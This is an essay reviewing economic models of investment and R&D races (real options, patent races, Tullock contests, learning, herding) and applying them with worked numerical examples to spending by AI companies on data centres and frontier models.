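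Firms have a different reason to wait if coming second is cheaper. *Strategic Real Option Exercising and Second-mover Advantage* (Dai, Jiang and Wang, 2022) models a market in which the follower learns from the leader's mistakes and pays less to enter, so each firm waits for the other to go first. The paper gives the example of the ulcer drug Zantac, which succeeded as a later entrant. Suppose that entering would earn a firm $10 billion a year after interest on its costs, and that going second would save it $100 billion. Each firm then enters at a rate of 10% a year, and the first entry takes five years on average, even though entering was profitable from the start.

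Learning from a rival's research has a similar effect. *Real options game models of R&D competition between asymmetric firms with spillovers* (Leung and Kwok) finds that firms do not try to preempt each other when one firm's research helps the other's. In *The Effects of Information on Strategic Investment and Welfare* (Thijssen, Huisman and Kort, 2003), the second firm learns from the first one's investment whether a market is profitable. The firms may then race to invest first or wait for each other, depending on whether the lead or the information is worth more.

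Firms may also wait because better technology is coming. In another model by Huisman and colleagues, if a better technology is likely to arrive fairly soon, the firm that waits for it does better than the firm that commits to the old one, so neither wants to go first. If it is likely to arrive very soon, both firms skip the old technology and race to adopt the new one. But each firm in this model can invest only once, whereas an AI company can buy chips this year and better chips next year, so it has less reason to wait.

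### Which conditions hold for AI

The size of the prize, the time it takes to build and the shortage of inputs give firms reasons to invest early, although uncertainty alone would seem to favour waiting. The range of forecasts Zuckerberg gave investors for the arrival of transformative AI, from a few years to seven or more, corresponds very roughly to a hazard rate of 15 to 30% a year. Estimates of its value vary even more. In Weeds's model, firms facing such a slow and uncertain prize might well all hold back.

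A large data centre can take years to build, especially if it needs a new power supply. A firm that waits for proof may therefore start building only when it already wants to use the site, which is the risk Zuckerberg described. Supplies may also run short. Cahn describes cloud companies competing for land, power, generators and cooling systems, and smaller firms that fear they will never get another chance if they don't buy now. Weeds notes that a shortage of skilled workers would also make early investment more valuable. However, rivals can see a data centre going up and respond before it opens, which makes it harder to gain a lead by building first.

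A firm that could easily resell its chips would lose little by buying early. But Pindyck observes that even new computers resell for well below their purchase price. Cahn reports industry experts saying that nobody will train a frontier model in the same data centre twice, because its chips will be out of date by the time the first model is finished. Older chips can still run finished models, but they would be worth least if AI disappointed, because every builder would then have chips to spare. The spending is therefore hard to reverse, which would give a firm without rivals a strong reason to wait. For a lab without a profitable older business, losing that money could mean bankruptcy, as Amodei has warned.

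The weakest part of the case for racing is its assumption about how long a lead lasts. The $3,000 billion stake in the two-firm example assumes that the winner stays ahead forever, and at 10% interest it is equivalent to $300 billion a year forever. If imitators eventually catch up and the losers then get their old business back, the stake is smaller. If the technology has a 15% chance of working, a firm facing an equal rival needs a stake of at least $2,667 billion to justify spending $200 billion, so the lead would have to last more than 20 years. A one-year lead would be worth less than $300 billion, too little to justify the race even if the firm were certain that the technology would work.

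In late 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are only months behind the best closed ones. If transformative AI spreads as quickly, few firms should pay much to be first. Most should prefer to let another firm take the risk and then copy the result, as in Dai and colleagues' model.

The leader could still stay ahead if AI speeds up AI research, because a few months' lead might then grow. Weeds points out that when a firm's chance of success rises with its experience, the first mover has a lasting advantage and preemption becomes more attractive. A leader that keeps improving might also stay a few months ahead for many years, and customers might pay a lot for the best model. But the continued spending this requires would reduce what the lead is worth.

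Imitators can copy a model much faster than they can build the data centres to run it for millions of customers. Even a firm that plans to copy the winner may therefore want to build computing capacity early.

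## How much a race spends in total

The firms in the earlier examples could only accept or reject a project of fixed size. Real firms also choose how much to spend. A firm that would turn down a $200 billion project at odds of 10% might still spend $50 billion, so doubt may shrink a firm's budget without keeping it out of the race. Total spending then depends on how many firms take part and how each responds to the others.

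### Three models of a patent race

Economists first studied this problem as a race for a patent. In *Market Structure and Innovation* (Loury, 1979), several identical firms each pay for their research once, at the start. The amount a firm pays sets its hazard rate of success, which stays constant until one firm succeeds and takes the whole prize. A firm's chance of having won by a given date is its share of the combined hazard rate multiplied by the chance that any firm has succeeded by then. If five firms each have a hazard rate of 10% a year, the chance that one of them succeeds within five years is 92%, and each firm has an 18% chance of winning in that time.

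In a race with at least two firms, adding another makes each firm spend less, because each dollar of research is less likely to win. The combined effort still rises, so the first success comes sooner. Loury also finds that each firm spends more than would be best for the firms as a group, because it ignores how its spending lowers the others' chances of winning.

Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1980), in *Uncertainty, Industrial Structure, and the Speed of R&D*, found that competition in research increases innovation, possibly beyond what is best for society, and that firms may work too fast and take too few risks. According to Reinganum's (1989) survey, *The Timing of Innovation*, Dasgupta and Stiglitz also analysed a race that works like an auction, in which each firm's spending determines its date of invention and the firm with the earliest date wins.

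Lee and Wilde (1980), in a reformulation also called *Market Structure and Innovation*, changed one of Loury's assumptions and reversed one of his results. Their firms pay for research every year until one succeeds, and each spends more per year when it has more rivals. A lone firm can keep trying until it succeeds, so spending more only gets it the prize sooner, while a firm with rivals could lose the prize by being slow. Rivals also shorten how long a firm expects to keep paying, so each dollar added to its yearly budget costs it less in total. Loury's firms pay in full at the start, so they save nothing when the race ends early.

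The table below applies both models to a $2,000 billion prize that is certain to be within reach, at 10% interest. A $100 billion budget gives a firm a hazard rate of 20% a year, and doubling that rate takes four times the budget. Firms pay their budget once in Loury's model and every year in Lee and Wilde's. Amounts are in billions of dollars, and the figures for the whole race are averages in today's money.

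| Firms | Loury: each firm | Loury: all firms | Lee and Wilde: each firm per year | Lee and Wilde: each firm, whole race | Lee and Wilde: all firms, whole race |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 245 | 491 | 212 | 311 | 622 |
| 5 | 151 | 754 | 321 | 170 | 848 |

So the models differ mostly in how fast firms spend. In this example, each firm in both models spends less over the whole race when it has more rivals, but the firms together spend more. Lee and Wilde's race lasts about seven months on average with five firms, compared with 21 months with two. An AI company has both kinds of cost. It pays for most of a data centre before using it, but it can stop paying for electricity and researchers if a rival wins.

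### From a patent race to a contest

Loury's model becomes much simpler if a firm's hazard rate is proportional to its spending and the interest rate is close to zero. The date of success then hardly matters, and a firm's chance of winning is its share of total spending, so a firm that pays for a fifth of the research has a one-in-five chance. Economists call this a Tullock contest, after Gordon Tullock, who used it to study firms that compete for political favours. *Optimal sequential contests* (Hinnosaar, 2018) sets out the equivalence and credits Baye and Hoppe (2003) with the first proof.

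A positive interest rate has the same effect in the formula as one more competitor, so the approximation is most accurate when firms expect a short race. Deadlines also complicate the approximation. *Tournaments with a Standard* (2024) considers a patent race in which innovations earn nothing after a certain date, so extra spending also makes it more likely that some firm wins at all. The firm's odds p include a time limit of this kind, but the calculation here keeps p fixed regardless of how much the firms spend or what they learn by trying.

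Let firm i spend x, and let X be the total spending of all n firms. If transformative AI arrives in time, the firm gains W with probability x/X and otherwise loses L. Its expected payoff is

p × [(x/X) × W − (1 − x/X) × L] − x = (x/X) × p(W + L) − pL − x

The term pL is the same whatever the firm spends, so the firm competes for the expected stake, p(W + L). It should keep raising its budget until one more dollar adds exactly one dollar to what it expects to win:

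p(W + L) × (X − x)/X² = 1

Identical firms all spend the same amount, so X = nx. Putting this into the equation gives

spending per firm = (n − 1)/n² × p(W + L)

total spending = (n − 1)/n × p(W + L)

Suppose five firms see a 10% chance of transformative AI, with a prize of $2,000 billion for winning and a loss of $1,000 billion for coming second. The expected stake is 10% of the $3,000 billion difference, or $300 billion. Each firm spends 4/25 of that, or $48 billion, so together they spend $240 billion. This is more than the expected prize of $200 billion (10% of $2,000 billion).

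Each firm has a one-in-five chance of winning the stake, which is worth $60 billion to it on average. It spends $48 billion and loses another $100 billion whether or not it competes, so it expects to lose $88 billion overall. If it dropped out while the others carried on, it would expect to lose $100 billion, so all five stay in. The next table shows the results for other numbers of firms, in billions of dollars.

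| Firms | Spending per firm | Total spending | Expected payoff per firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75 | 150 | −25 |
| 3 | 67 | 200 | −67 |
| 5 | 48 | 240 | −88 |
| 10 | 27 | 270 | −97 |

As in Loury's model, a new rival lowers each firm's spending but raises the total, which approaches the full $300 billion as the number of firms grows. Unlike the yes-or-no choice, this formula has no break-even odds. At odds of 1%, the five firms would still spend $24 billion in total.

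Economists call the share of a prize that competitors spend trying to win it rent dissipation. The five firms spend 80% of the expected stake, or 120% of the expected prize. They can exceed 100% only because they are incumbents that cannot escape L, whereas a firm that can walk away at no cost never has to accept an expected loss. If L were zero and W stayed at $2,000 billion, the five firms would spend $160 billion in total, and each would expect to gain $8 billion. Five startups with an L of zero and a prize of $3,000 billion would spend $48 billion each, like the incumbents, but each would expect to gain $12 billion. With five identical firms, total spending exceeds the expected prize only when L is more than a quarter of W.

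In this contest, spending affects only which firm wins. If all five firms halved their budgets, each would have the same chance of winning as before, and together they would save $120 billion. But a firm that halved its budget alone would save $24 billion and lose about $27 billion in expected winnings.

### How much an extra dollar counts

The formula assumes that a firm which outspends a rival two to one is twice as likely to win, but spending may matter more or less than that. A more general version makes each firm's chance of winning proportional to its spending raised to a power, τ, so spending is more decisive when τ is higher. *From Monopoly to Competition* (2021) gives a formula in which total spending is τ times the amount above, up to the full stake. When τ is 0.5, a firm that spends twice as much as a rival is only about 1.4 times as likely to win, and the five firms spend $120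 billion. When τ is 1.25, they spend the entire $300 billion, and each expects to do no better than if it dropped out. When τ is 2 or more, even two firms spend the whole stake.

τ is hard to estimate for AI. Scaling laws generally show diminishing returns to computing power, which would make τ low. But if a slightly better model is enough to capture most of the market, or to pull ahead in AI research, a small difference in spending could decide who wins.

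In the extreme case, an all-pay auction, the highest spender wins for certain and everyone else still pays. *Search Contests* (2026) cites a 1996 result by Baye, Kovenock and de Vries that identical bidders together spend, on average, as much as the prize is worth, so their average profit is zero. Each has to keep its bid unpredictable, because a rival who knew the bid could beat it by a dollar.

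*Search Contests* finds that firms can spend as much as the whole prize is worth without any such guessing. Its contestants pay for each attempt, can't see one another's results, and stop when they have a result they think is good enough. The best result wins. Suppose five AI companies compete for a $300 billion prize with training runs that cost $1 billion each. In equilibrium, each company stops once it has a result that only one run in 60 would reach. That takes 60 runs on average, so each company spends an average of $60 billion, and together they spend an average of $300 billion, the full value of the prize.

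### What keeps firms out

Spending is higher when firms are identical and can each buy any amount of research, but costs that a firm must pay just to take part push it down. In the contest formula, a firm gains p(W + L)/n² by taking part rather than staying out, which is $12 billion when there are five firms. If each also had to spend $15 billion on basics that gave it no advantage, a fifth firm would stay out. This would save little, because the other four would still spend $225 billion on competing and $60 billion on the basics. Similarly, Loury finds that when research has increasing returns at first, the number of firms is finite, but they keep entering until no expected profit is left.

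Weaker firms have less reason to enter. If the other firms spend X dollars in total, a new firm's first dollar buys it about a 1/X chance of winning, so it should enter only if its expected stake is greater than X. For example, if four firms each have an expected stake of $300 billion, they spend $225 billion in total, and a fifth firm with an expected stake of $200 billion should stay out. A fifth firm with an expected stake of $300 billion should also stay out if it has to pay 50% more than the others for the same computing power.

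The result is more extreme if a team cares mainly about winning. Some models of a race to AGI assume that each team maximises its chance of success, as long as it does not expect to lose money. Suppose the prize is worth $300 billion on average, no team has an existing business to lose, and one team's research costs 20% more than the other's. The stronger team spends the full $300 billion, and the weaker one stays out because it could not break even. If the stronger team wanted profit instead, it would spend only about $42 billion, and the weaker team, still set on winning, would enter and spend $250 billion. In these models only the most competitive team takes part, or several if they are exactly tied, so the number of serious competitors should stay small. More than one company is racing, which suggests that they are closely matched or that some of them care about profit.

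### When a firm falls behind

The firms in Loury's model can never get ahead, because past research does not improve their current chances. If experience does help, a small head start can be enough to deter a rival from entering the race. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* shows that this can happen even when luck decides who makes the discovery. Suppose research would be profitable for one firm, but not for two that both continued to the end. The firm that started earlier will be the first to have enough experience to make continuing worthwhile despite its rival. The follower would then have to quit, so it does better not to start, even if its chance of winning is almost as good as the leader's.

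The follower has a reason to stay in the race if it can overtake the leader. It might complete an intermediate stage first, or make progress that the leader notices too late to respond to. Both seem possible in AI, because each generation of models gives companies a new chance to get ahead, and research results are easier to hide than data centres.

Christopher Harris and John Vickers studied such races in more detail. In their 1985 model, as Gilbert explains, a firm is certain to succeed once its total research passes a threshold. Firms compete hard while they are close, but one that falls far enough behind drops out, and the leader can then proceed as if it were alone. A firm may have this advantage without having done more research, if it values the prize more or can do research more cheaply. Their 1987 model has several stages and adds chance, so a laggard can catch up, but the leader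 usually spends at least as much as before and is more likely to win.

A simple example shows how much this can reduce spending. Two firms compete for a stake of $300 billion, which goes to the first to win two stages, and each stage is a Tullock contest. They spend $49 billion each on the first stage. On the second, the leader spends $42 billion and the laggard only $14 billion, because the laggard needs two wins in a row. If the laggard wins the second stage, the firms are tied and spend $75 billion each on the third. On average, they spend $192 billion in total, which is more than the $150 billion they would spend on a single contest, because they have more chances to spend, but well below the full stake.

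Deng, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests*, find that this kind of discouragement can keep firms' total spending below the value of the prize, even when the series of battles could go on forever. The result holds for best-of-several series and for tugs-of-war, in which a firm wins by getting far enough ahead. But they also construct a contest over who is the incumbent, in which a volatile environment keeps both sides trying and total spending comes close to the prize's full value. If new methods keep changing which AI companies lead, laggards have less reason to give up.

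Firms that are behind may even spend more than leaders. Gilbert describes simulations by Ulrich Doraszelski in which a firm's chance of success depends on both its current research and its accumulated knowledge. A leader with a lot of knowledge can cut its spending, while the follower works harder to catch up. This always happens when more experience brings diminishing returns. It can also happen when the returns are increasing, once the follower has learned enough.

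### When several firms share the market

Several AI companies might end up with profitable businesses, but this makes the race less expensive only if a firm keeps some of its profit even when its spending falls behind. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) uses the contest formula for shares of a prize, with a firm's profit rising as its own technology improves and falling as its rivals' does. If five firms share the stake in proportion to their spending, each has the same expected payoff as if its share were its probability of winning everything, so together they still spend $240 billion. If half the stake were divided equally among the five whatever they spent, they would compete for the remaining $150 billion and spend $120 billion.

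The share of the prize money that competitors spend can also depend on the size of each prize. In the basic Tullock contest, the share is the same for any prize. *Success functions in large contests* (2024) studies contests with many winners in which each additional unit of effort costs more than the last, and finds that competitors spend a larger share when each prize is larger. For very large prizes, the paper's formula puts their total costs above the total they can win, but a competitor that could withdraw for free would not accept such a loss.

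Competition after the discovery also limits how many firms invest. Gilbert illustrates this with a model by Dasgupta and Stiglitz in which firms can pay a fixed sum to develop the same new technology. Suppose the sum is $60 billion and the market would yield profits worth $300 billion. Five firms could cover their costs if they shared that profit without cutting prices. If competition halved the total profit, only two could. If two firms with the technology would push prices down to cost, no second firm would invest after the first had succeeded, and the first would keep its monopoly even without a patent.

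### When rivals can see the budget

The calculations so far assume that firms choose their budgets at the same time, but AI companies often announce theirs, and rivals can watch data centres being built. Hinnosaar shows that with three or more firms, this visibility raises total spending. If the five firms in our example commit in turn, each seeing what earlier firms have spent, they spend 96% of the expected stake, or about $288 billion. When they choose at the same time, they spend 80%, or $240 billion. Without this visibility, it would take about 24 firms to spend as much as the five do with it.

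A firm that moves early spends more to discourage those that come after it. Later firms cut back, but by less than the early firm added, so total spending rises. In the example, the first firm spends about $133 billion and the last about $12 billion. The first has the best chance of winning and the highest expected payoff of the five, but it gains only about $6 billion by taking part rather than staying out. When budgets were secret, every firm gained $12 billion by taking part. Each firm would like to commit before its rivals, but all five would do better if their budgets were secret. With only two firms, the order doesn't affect what they spend.

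Visibility can also have the opposite effect if a firm can commit to a threat. Hinnosaar notes an extension by Dasgupta and Stiglitz in which the first firm commits to raising its spending enormously if anyone else enters. The others then stay out, and the first firm never has to carry out the threat. An AI company would find it hard to make such a threat believable, because if a rival entered anyway, the company could lose more by carrying it out than by backing down.

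Ordinary announcements may also fail to make rivals spend less. Each firm in Hinnosaar's model makes one irreversible decision, but Zuckerberg told investors that Meta could build more slowly if superintelligence came late. A rival that expects Meta to slow down has less reason to cut its own budget. Chip contracts and half-finished data centres should discourage a rival more than a spending forecast does, because a company cannot easily recover the money it has committed to them.

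## How beliefs about feasibility and about rivals drive spending

The contest formula treats p as fixed, but a firm that doubts transformative AI is feasible should revise its odds as research succeeds or fails. It can also learn from its rivals, since their results and budgets give some idea of what they know.

### What years without success do to the odds

Suppose firms do not know whether their methods can produce transformative AI at all. If the methods can, success comes at some hazard rate. If they can't, no amount of research helps. Let p be a firm's initial belief that the methods can work, and let Λ be the firms' cumulative effort, which is their combined hazard rate added up over the years they have worked. A feasible project goes without success for that long with probability e^(−Λ). Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, then gives the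 firm's new belief:

p·e^(−Λ) / (1 − p + p·e^(−Λ))

A belief that starts at 20% falls to 8.4% after Λ = 1 and to 3.3% after Λ = 2. A single firm with a hazard rate of 20% a year takes five years to reach Λ = 1. Two such firms working in public take two and a half years, because each also learns from the other's failures.

This p is slightly higher than the odds in the earlier examples, because those also required success within the life of the investment. A firm that puts feasibility at 20% and expects Λ to reach 2 in that time should put its odds of succeeding by then at about 17%.

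In the research race of Awaya and Krishna, a firm stops once its belief falls to the break-even level, which was 10% in the earlier example. Starting from 20%, a lone firm would give up after about four years and two firms after about two. Either way, the chance that anyone succeeds before then is 11%, so the second firm speeds up the search without making success more likely.

Firms in that model either work at full speed or quit. Malueg and Tsutsui (1997), in *Dynamic R&D Competition with Learning*, let firms choose how hard to work, and find that they cut spending as time passes without success and may eventually leave the race. Hussain, in *A R&D Race with Dual Uncertainties*, studies a similar race in which firms are unsure both whether the innovation is possible and how long it would take. He finds that each firm's research effort equals its current belief in feasibility multiplied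 by the effort it would make if it were sure. A firm with a belief of 20% therefore makes a fifth of that effort, and because doubling effort quadruples its cost in this model, the firm spends only 4% as much. Under the contest formula, in which spending is proportional to the odds, it would spend 20% as much.

More rivals speed up a race like this at the start and slow it down later. In Hussain's model, each firm's initial effort is a third higher with five firms than with two, and combined initial effort is more than three times as high. Failure therefore discourages the five much sooner, and in the long run each does only two-fifths as much as it would with one rival. Research never stops completely, but this depends on the assumptions that a later prize is worth as much in today's money as an early one and that staying in the race costs nothing by itself. In Malueg and Tsutsui's model,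 firms quit if they must pay a fixed sum every year to take part.

Doubt about feasibility also keeps firms from entering. If entry costs $50 billion upfront and the prize is $2,000 billion, Hussain's formula allows 20 firms when they are certain that transformative AI is feasible, four when they put the chance at 20%, and fewer than two when they put it below 7.5%.

Hussain's example of such a race is cold fusion. In 1989, two chemists at the University of Utah were worried about a rival team and announced, before checking their experiment, that they had produced fusion at room temperature. Many laboratories tried to reproduce the result, but most failed, and only a few persistent believers continued the research.

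Delayed results can make investment rise and fall repeatedly. *Racing with a rearview mirror* (Klein, Marlats and Ménager, 2026) studies investors who learn a project's outcome only after a lag. A new project can pay only if the technology works and none of the projects already under way succeeds first. Suppose investors put the chance that the technology works at 20%, and that, if it does, the projects under way have a 37% chance of all failing (Λ = 1). A new project then has a 7.4% chance of winning. If the existing projects all fail and nobody has started another, belief in the technology drops to 8.4%, but a new project's chance rises to 8.4% because no earlier project is left to win. Investors who need odds of 8% to break even would therefore hold back when their belief is 20% and invest when it has fallen to 8.4%. Data centres also take years to build and use, so a pause in construction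 would not prove that firms had lost faith in AI, nor a revival that they had regained it.

The updating rule counts every year without transformative AI as a failure. This fits AI development poorly, because firms also see partial successes, which can raise the odds they assign to achieving transformative AI.

### What a rival's breakthrough reveals

A rival's partial success is both bad and good news for a firm, as Choi (1991) pointed out in *Dynamic R&D Competition under "Hazard Rate" Uncertainty*. It leaves the firm further behind, but it may also show that the project is easier than the firm thought.

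Suppose two equal firms must each complete two stages to win. They think there is a 20% chance that the first stage can be done at all, and they are sure that the second can. Each then has a 10% chance of winning. If the rival completes the first stage, the other firm learns that the stage is feasible, but it must now complete both stages before the rival completes its second, which has a probability of 25%. The rival's success has therefore more than doubled the other firm's chance of winning. If the firms had initially thought the first stage more than 50% likely to be feasible, the rival's success would have lowered that chance.

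An incumbent can be worse off after a rival's breakthrough and still have more reason to spend. With a prize of $2,000 billion and a loss of $1,000 billion from coming second, the breakthrough lowers the incumbent's expected result before research costs from a gain of $100 billion to a loss of $250 billion. But dropping out would now cost it the full $1,000 billion, compared with an expected $200 billion before. Staying in the race is therefore worth $750 billion to the firm, up from $300 billion. In the races with known feasibility described earlier, a firm that falls behind tends to slow down or quit, whereas in Choi's model it may speed up.

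*Experimentation in Dynamic R&D Competition* (Dosis and Muthoo, 2019) gives an example from physics. In 1986 Bednorz and Müller announced a ceramic that conducted electricity without resistance at 35 kelvin, which physicists had thought impossible. After another team presented a material that worked at about 90 kelvin, hundreds of scientists joined a race for fame and patents.

The same information can make firms do too little research, because each would like the other to pay for finding out whether the project is possible. In Dosis and Muthoo's model, where firms can stop and restart at any time, whether they free-ride in this way depends on the size of the prize, and a slightly larger prize can make them give up sooner. Suppose each attempt costs $10 billion and, if the technology works, has a 10% chance of completing one of the two stages. With a prize of $320 billion, a firm that falls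 behind gives up, so the leader no longer has a rival. Both firms therefore keep trying until they put the probability that the technology works at 45%, which is also where a single owner of both would stop. With a prize of $330 billion, the firm that falls behind stays in, which makes being ahead worth less. The firms then give up at 57%, although a single owner would continue down to 43%.

Even so, the firms waste money while they are active. A patient single owner would make one attempt at a time, but two competing firms often pay for two at once. A race can therefore lead firms to spend too much while hopes are high and too little once they fade. The prize in AI is probably large enough that firms stay in the race after falling behind, since several have kept spending after a rival took the lead.

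A leader whose success would encourage its rivals has a reason to hide it. Choi suggests this may be why firms shelve innovations. Dosis and Muthoo note that firms in their model would want to announce a breakthrough if it would make the laggard quit, and to conceal it otherwise. Song and Zhao (2018), in *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure*, drop Choi's assumption that everyone sees a breakthrough. In their model, a partial success has some value of its own, which a firm can secure by disclosing it. Firms disclose early successes, hide later ones in the hope that the rival is about to quit, and leave if they have found nothing after long enough. A rival's silence is then weaker evidence of failure than the updating rule assumes. This matters in AI, where labs can use a strong model internally for months before releasing or mentioning it.

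OpenAI gave a small example of Choi's effect in 2026. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) says the company reported starting a targeted effort on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere. The rumours suggested that the problem could be solved, but also that little time was left to solve it first. The episode shows how fast a lab can respond, but not how much it would spend, because a mathematical project costs far less than a data centre.

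The evidence is weaker for a more consequential case. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its unreleased model Claude Mythos Preview had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. The warning helped defenders, but competitors also learned from it what such a model could do. OpenAI soon expanded its own access programme for trusted cybersecurity users, but that programme had been running since February. Ding says one cannot tell from public records whether the disclosure changed OpenAI's release schedule.

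In Ding's model, a lab's warning affects a rival in two ways. It confirms a danger, which makes rushing less attractive, and it suggests that the lab has made progress, which makes catching up more valuable. The rival speeds up only if the second effect is stronger. Labs with the largest leads lose the most when rivals chase them, so they withhold warnings more often. A sensible rival therefore infers less progress from a voluntary warning than from one the lab was required to publish.

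### When the better-informed firm loses

Firms may also start with different information about feasibility. Awaya and Krishna study an incumbent and a startup that are identical except that the incumbent's private evidence is more accurate, and find an equilibrium in which the startup wins more often.

Suppose both firms initially put feasibility at 20% and should do research only if their belief is above 10%. The incumbent's evidence is correct 70% of the time and the startup's 60%. If the incumbent's evidence is bad, its belief falls to 9.7% and it stays out. The startup takes this into account, but if its own evidence is good, its belief is still 13.8%, so it carries on alone. The incumbent could learn what the startup knows only by paying for research until the startup revealed it, which would take too long to be worthwhile. In the other cases, the firms have equal chances. Overall, the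 startup has a 6.8% chance of winning and the incumbent 5.7%.

The startup has used all its evidence correctly, though it would look overconfident to an outsider because it is pursuing a project that a more knowledgeable firm has rejected. It may later regret staying too long, and the incumbent may regret leaving too early. Neither would gain from knowing less, because the incumbent's disadvantage comes from how much its choices reveal.

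In AI, the startups may be better informed, because frontier labs see the results of their own training runs long before anyone else. If so, a large company or fund that doubts transformative AI could reasonably raise its estimate of the odds when it sees OpenAI and Anthropic commit more money. It could also be wrong to do so, if the labs are spending for reasons unrelated to those results. Awaya and Krishna mention the fifth-generation computer project, which American and British firms abandoned once the Japanese consortium gave up.

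### Building because the rival might

A firm can also invest because of what it thinks its rival believes. In the earlier example, the winner gains $2,000 billion, the loser loses $3,000 billion and a project costs $200 billion. A firm should build at odds above 10% whatever its rival does, and at odds above 8% if it is sure that the rival will build. Suppose two firms both put the odds at 9%, but each thinks the other puts them at 15%. Each expects the other to build, so it builds too. Each then sees the other building, which seems to confirm its mistaken belief that the other puts the odds at 15%.

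Even firms that make no such mistake can end up racing. Baliga and Sjöström (2004), in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, analyse two governments that would rather not arm but will if they expect the other to. A tiny chance that a government is the kind that always arms can make an arms race certain, because some cautious governments will arm against that possibility and others will arm against them.

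The two-firm example can produce the same spiral. Suppose each firm's odds are equally likely to lie anywhere between 8% and 10.1%, and each knows only its own. Only about 5% of firms would build whatever their rival did. But a 5% chance of facing one of them is enough to make a firm at 9.9% build. The chance of facing a builder is then about 10%, which is enough for a firm at 9.8%, and so on until every firm builds. Both firms would have done better by holding back. If the odds ranged from 6% to 10.1% instead, the spiral would stop with about 6% of firms building. It spreads widely only when many firms are already close to building.

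Baliga and Sjöström find that non-binding talk can stop such a race. If governments that always arm are rare enough, there is an equilibrium in which exchanging messages lowers the chance of an arms race from certainty to almost zero. The governments that most want to match their opponent send a tough message, because it settles what both will do. The most peaceful and the most aggressive send a friendly one, because they mainly want the other side not to arm. At odds above 10%, the two firms face a prisoner's dilemma, so talk would not help them.

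Fear of being misunderstood can have the same result. *Conflict Games with Payoff Uncertainty* describes a player who isn't hostile but can't rule out that the opponent thinks it is. An AI executive may talk about building aggressively to reassure investors and still convince a cautious rival that it has to build. Doubts about whether a rival would act rationally can also matter, as in a 2026 model by Fudenberg and Koh described in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026).

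### Why optimists count for more

When firms disagree about the odds, the optimists do most of the spending. Suppose five firms compete for a stake of $3,000 billion in the contest from the previous section. If all five put the odds at 5%, they spend $120 billion in total. If one firm raises its estimate to 20%, it spends $108 billion, the other four cut their budgets from $24 billion to $8 billion each, and the total rises only to $141 billion. If a second firm also raises its estimate to 20%, the two optimists spend $150 billion each, the other three drop out, and the total rises to $300 billion. That is more than the $264 billion that all five would spend if they shared the average estimate of 11%.

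Sceptics do not always retreat. In the build-or-not example, a project of standard size always gives a firm an even chance, so a single optimist can lead a sceptic to build too.

The firm most eager to invest is also likely to be overestimating its odds. If the evidence justifies odds of 10% and five firms' estimates vary around that with a standard deviation of five percentage points, the highest estimate will be about 16% on average. A firm that finds itself more optimistic than all its rivals should consider what they might know that it doesn't, as the startup in Awaya and Krishna's model does.

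### Copying other firms

If firms decide one after another, the early ones can have too much influence. Suppose a technology is as likely to work as not, each firm's private evidence is right 70% of the time, and a firm invests if it thinks success more likely than failure. If the first two firms invest on good evidence, a third with bad evidence still puts the chance of success at 70%. It invests, and so does every later firm, whatever its own evidence. If the technology doesn't work, there is a 9% chance that the first two firms both have misleading evidence and start such a wave. Economists call this statistical herding. *Herding Through Booms and Busts* (Schaal and Taschereau-Dumouchel, 2023) shows that it can cause a boom and then a bust when investors are at first too optimistic about a technology that proves unproductive.

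Managers may also copy one another to protect their careers. In Scharfstein and Stein's *Herd Behavior and Investment* (1990), managers ignore what they privately know and imitate other managers' investments. Employers can't observe a manager's ability, so they judge it from the manager's decisions and how those turn out. If able managers tend to see the same evidence, a failed investment hurts a manager's reputation less when others made it too, because the failure looks more like bad luck.

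Scharfstein and Stein thought that herding required able managers to make similar mistakes. In a comment on their paper, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000) show that herding generally does not require this. Suppose a project has a 60% chance of gaining $100 billion and a 40% chance of losing $200 billion, for an average loss of $20 billion. One manager sees good evidence, of a kind that is right 70% of the time, and invests. A second manager sees equally strong bad evidence, which cancels out the first manager's good evidence and returns the chance of success to 60%. Shareholders would want the second manager to refuse, but a manager who wants to look like a good forecaster will back the more likely outcome and invest.

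This version of the argument poorly explains why firms bet on transformative AI they think unlikely. If managers and the people judging them all think it unlikely, a manager who wants to look like a good forecaster should stay out. Managers concerned about their reputation could still choose to build if shareholders would forgive them for a failure shared by every large company but not for missing a revolution, or if shareholders judge them on whether AI is profitable at all.

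### Telling the motives apart

A large budget could reflect any of these motives, which makes it harder to infer from a firm's spending how likely the firm thinks transformative AI is. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, treats investment as an implicit forecast but warns that firms may be spending because they fear the consequences of falling behind. It adds that a few very large companies may have few other investments as attractive.

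It would be more revealing to see how a firm reacts when its main rival stops, and this depends on why the rival stopped. A court order against the rival would remove a competitor without saying anything about the technology. A decision to quit after disappointing results would do both. The motives predict different responses:

| Why the firm is building | A court stops the rival | The rival quits after poor results |
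|---|---|---|
| It holds high odds of its own | Keeps building | Keeps building, unless the results change its mind |
| It fears that the rival will win | Cuts back | Cuts back |
| It takes the rival's spending as evidence | Keeps building | Cuts back |
| Its managers want to do what others do | Keeps building if other firms do | Cuts back if other firms do |

The court order separates fear of a rival from the other motives, as long as no other competitor is about to take the rival's place. A firm with high odds of success might even build more, since it would have a better chance of winning.

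Reputational copying should also be stronger among hired executives whom a board can dismiss than at a company like Meta, where Zuckerberg controls most of the votes. Internal forecasts would be better evidence of motive. A manager copying others for reputational reasons would approve projects that the company's own analysts expected to lose money, even after counting what the company would lose to a rival by not building. If the analysts' case for building depended on that loss, the motive would be fear of the rival. A sincere believer's forecasts would justify the project even without a rival.

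## What patent races and laboratory experiments show

A firm that builds out of fear of its rivals should respond to what they do. The AI race is too young to show much about whether firms behave this way, but drug companies, disk-drive makers and biologists have run similar races for decades, and economists have paid volunteers to play simplified versions. The results of these races and experiments bear on four predictions: that rivals' spending affects a firm's own, that those who fall behind give up, that a race can cost more than the prize is worth, and that rushing lowers quality.

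### Whether firms respond to their rivals' budgets

Cockburn and Henderson, in *Racing to Invest?* (1994), tested the first prediction with confidential records from ten drug companies, five American and five European. Cockburn says in *Risk and Return* (1999), a book from the British health economics institute OHE, that the ten did about a quarter of the world's pharmaceutical research. The records covered 20 years and showed what each company spent on narrowly defined programmes, such as the search for ACE inhibitors, a class of drugs for high blood pressure.

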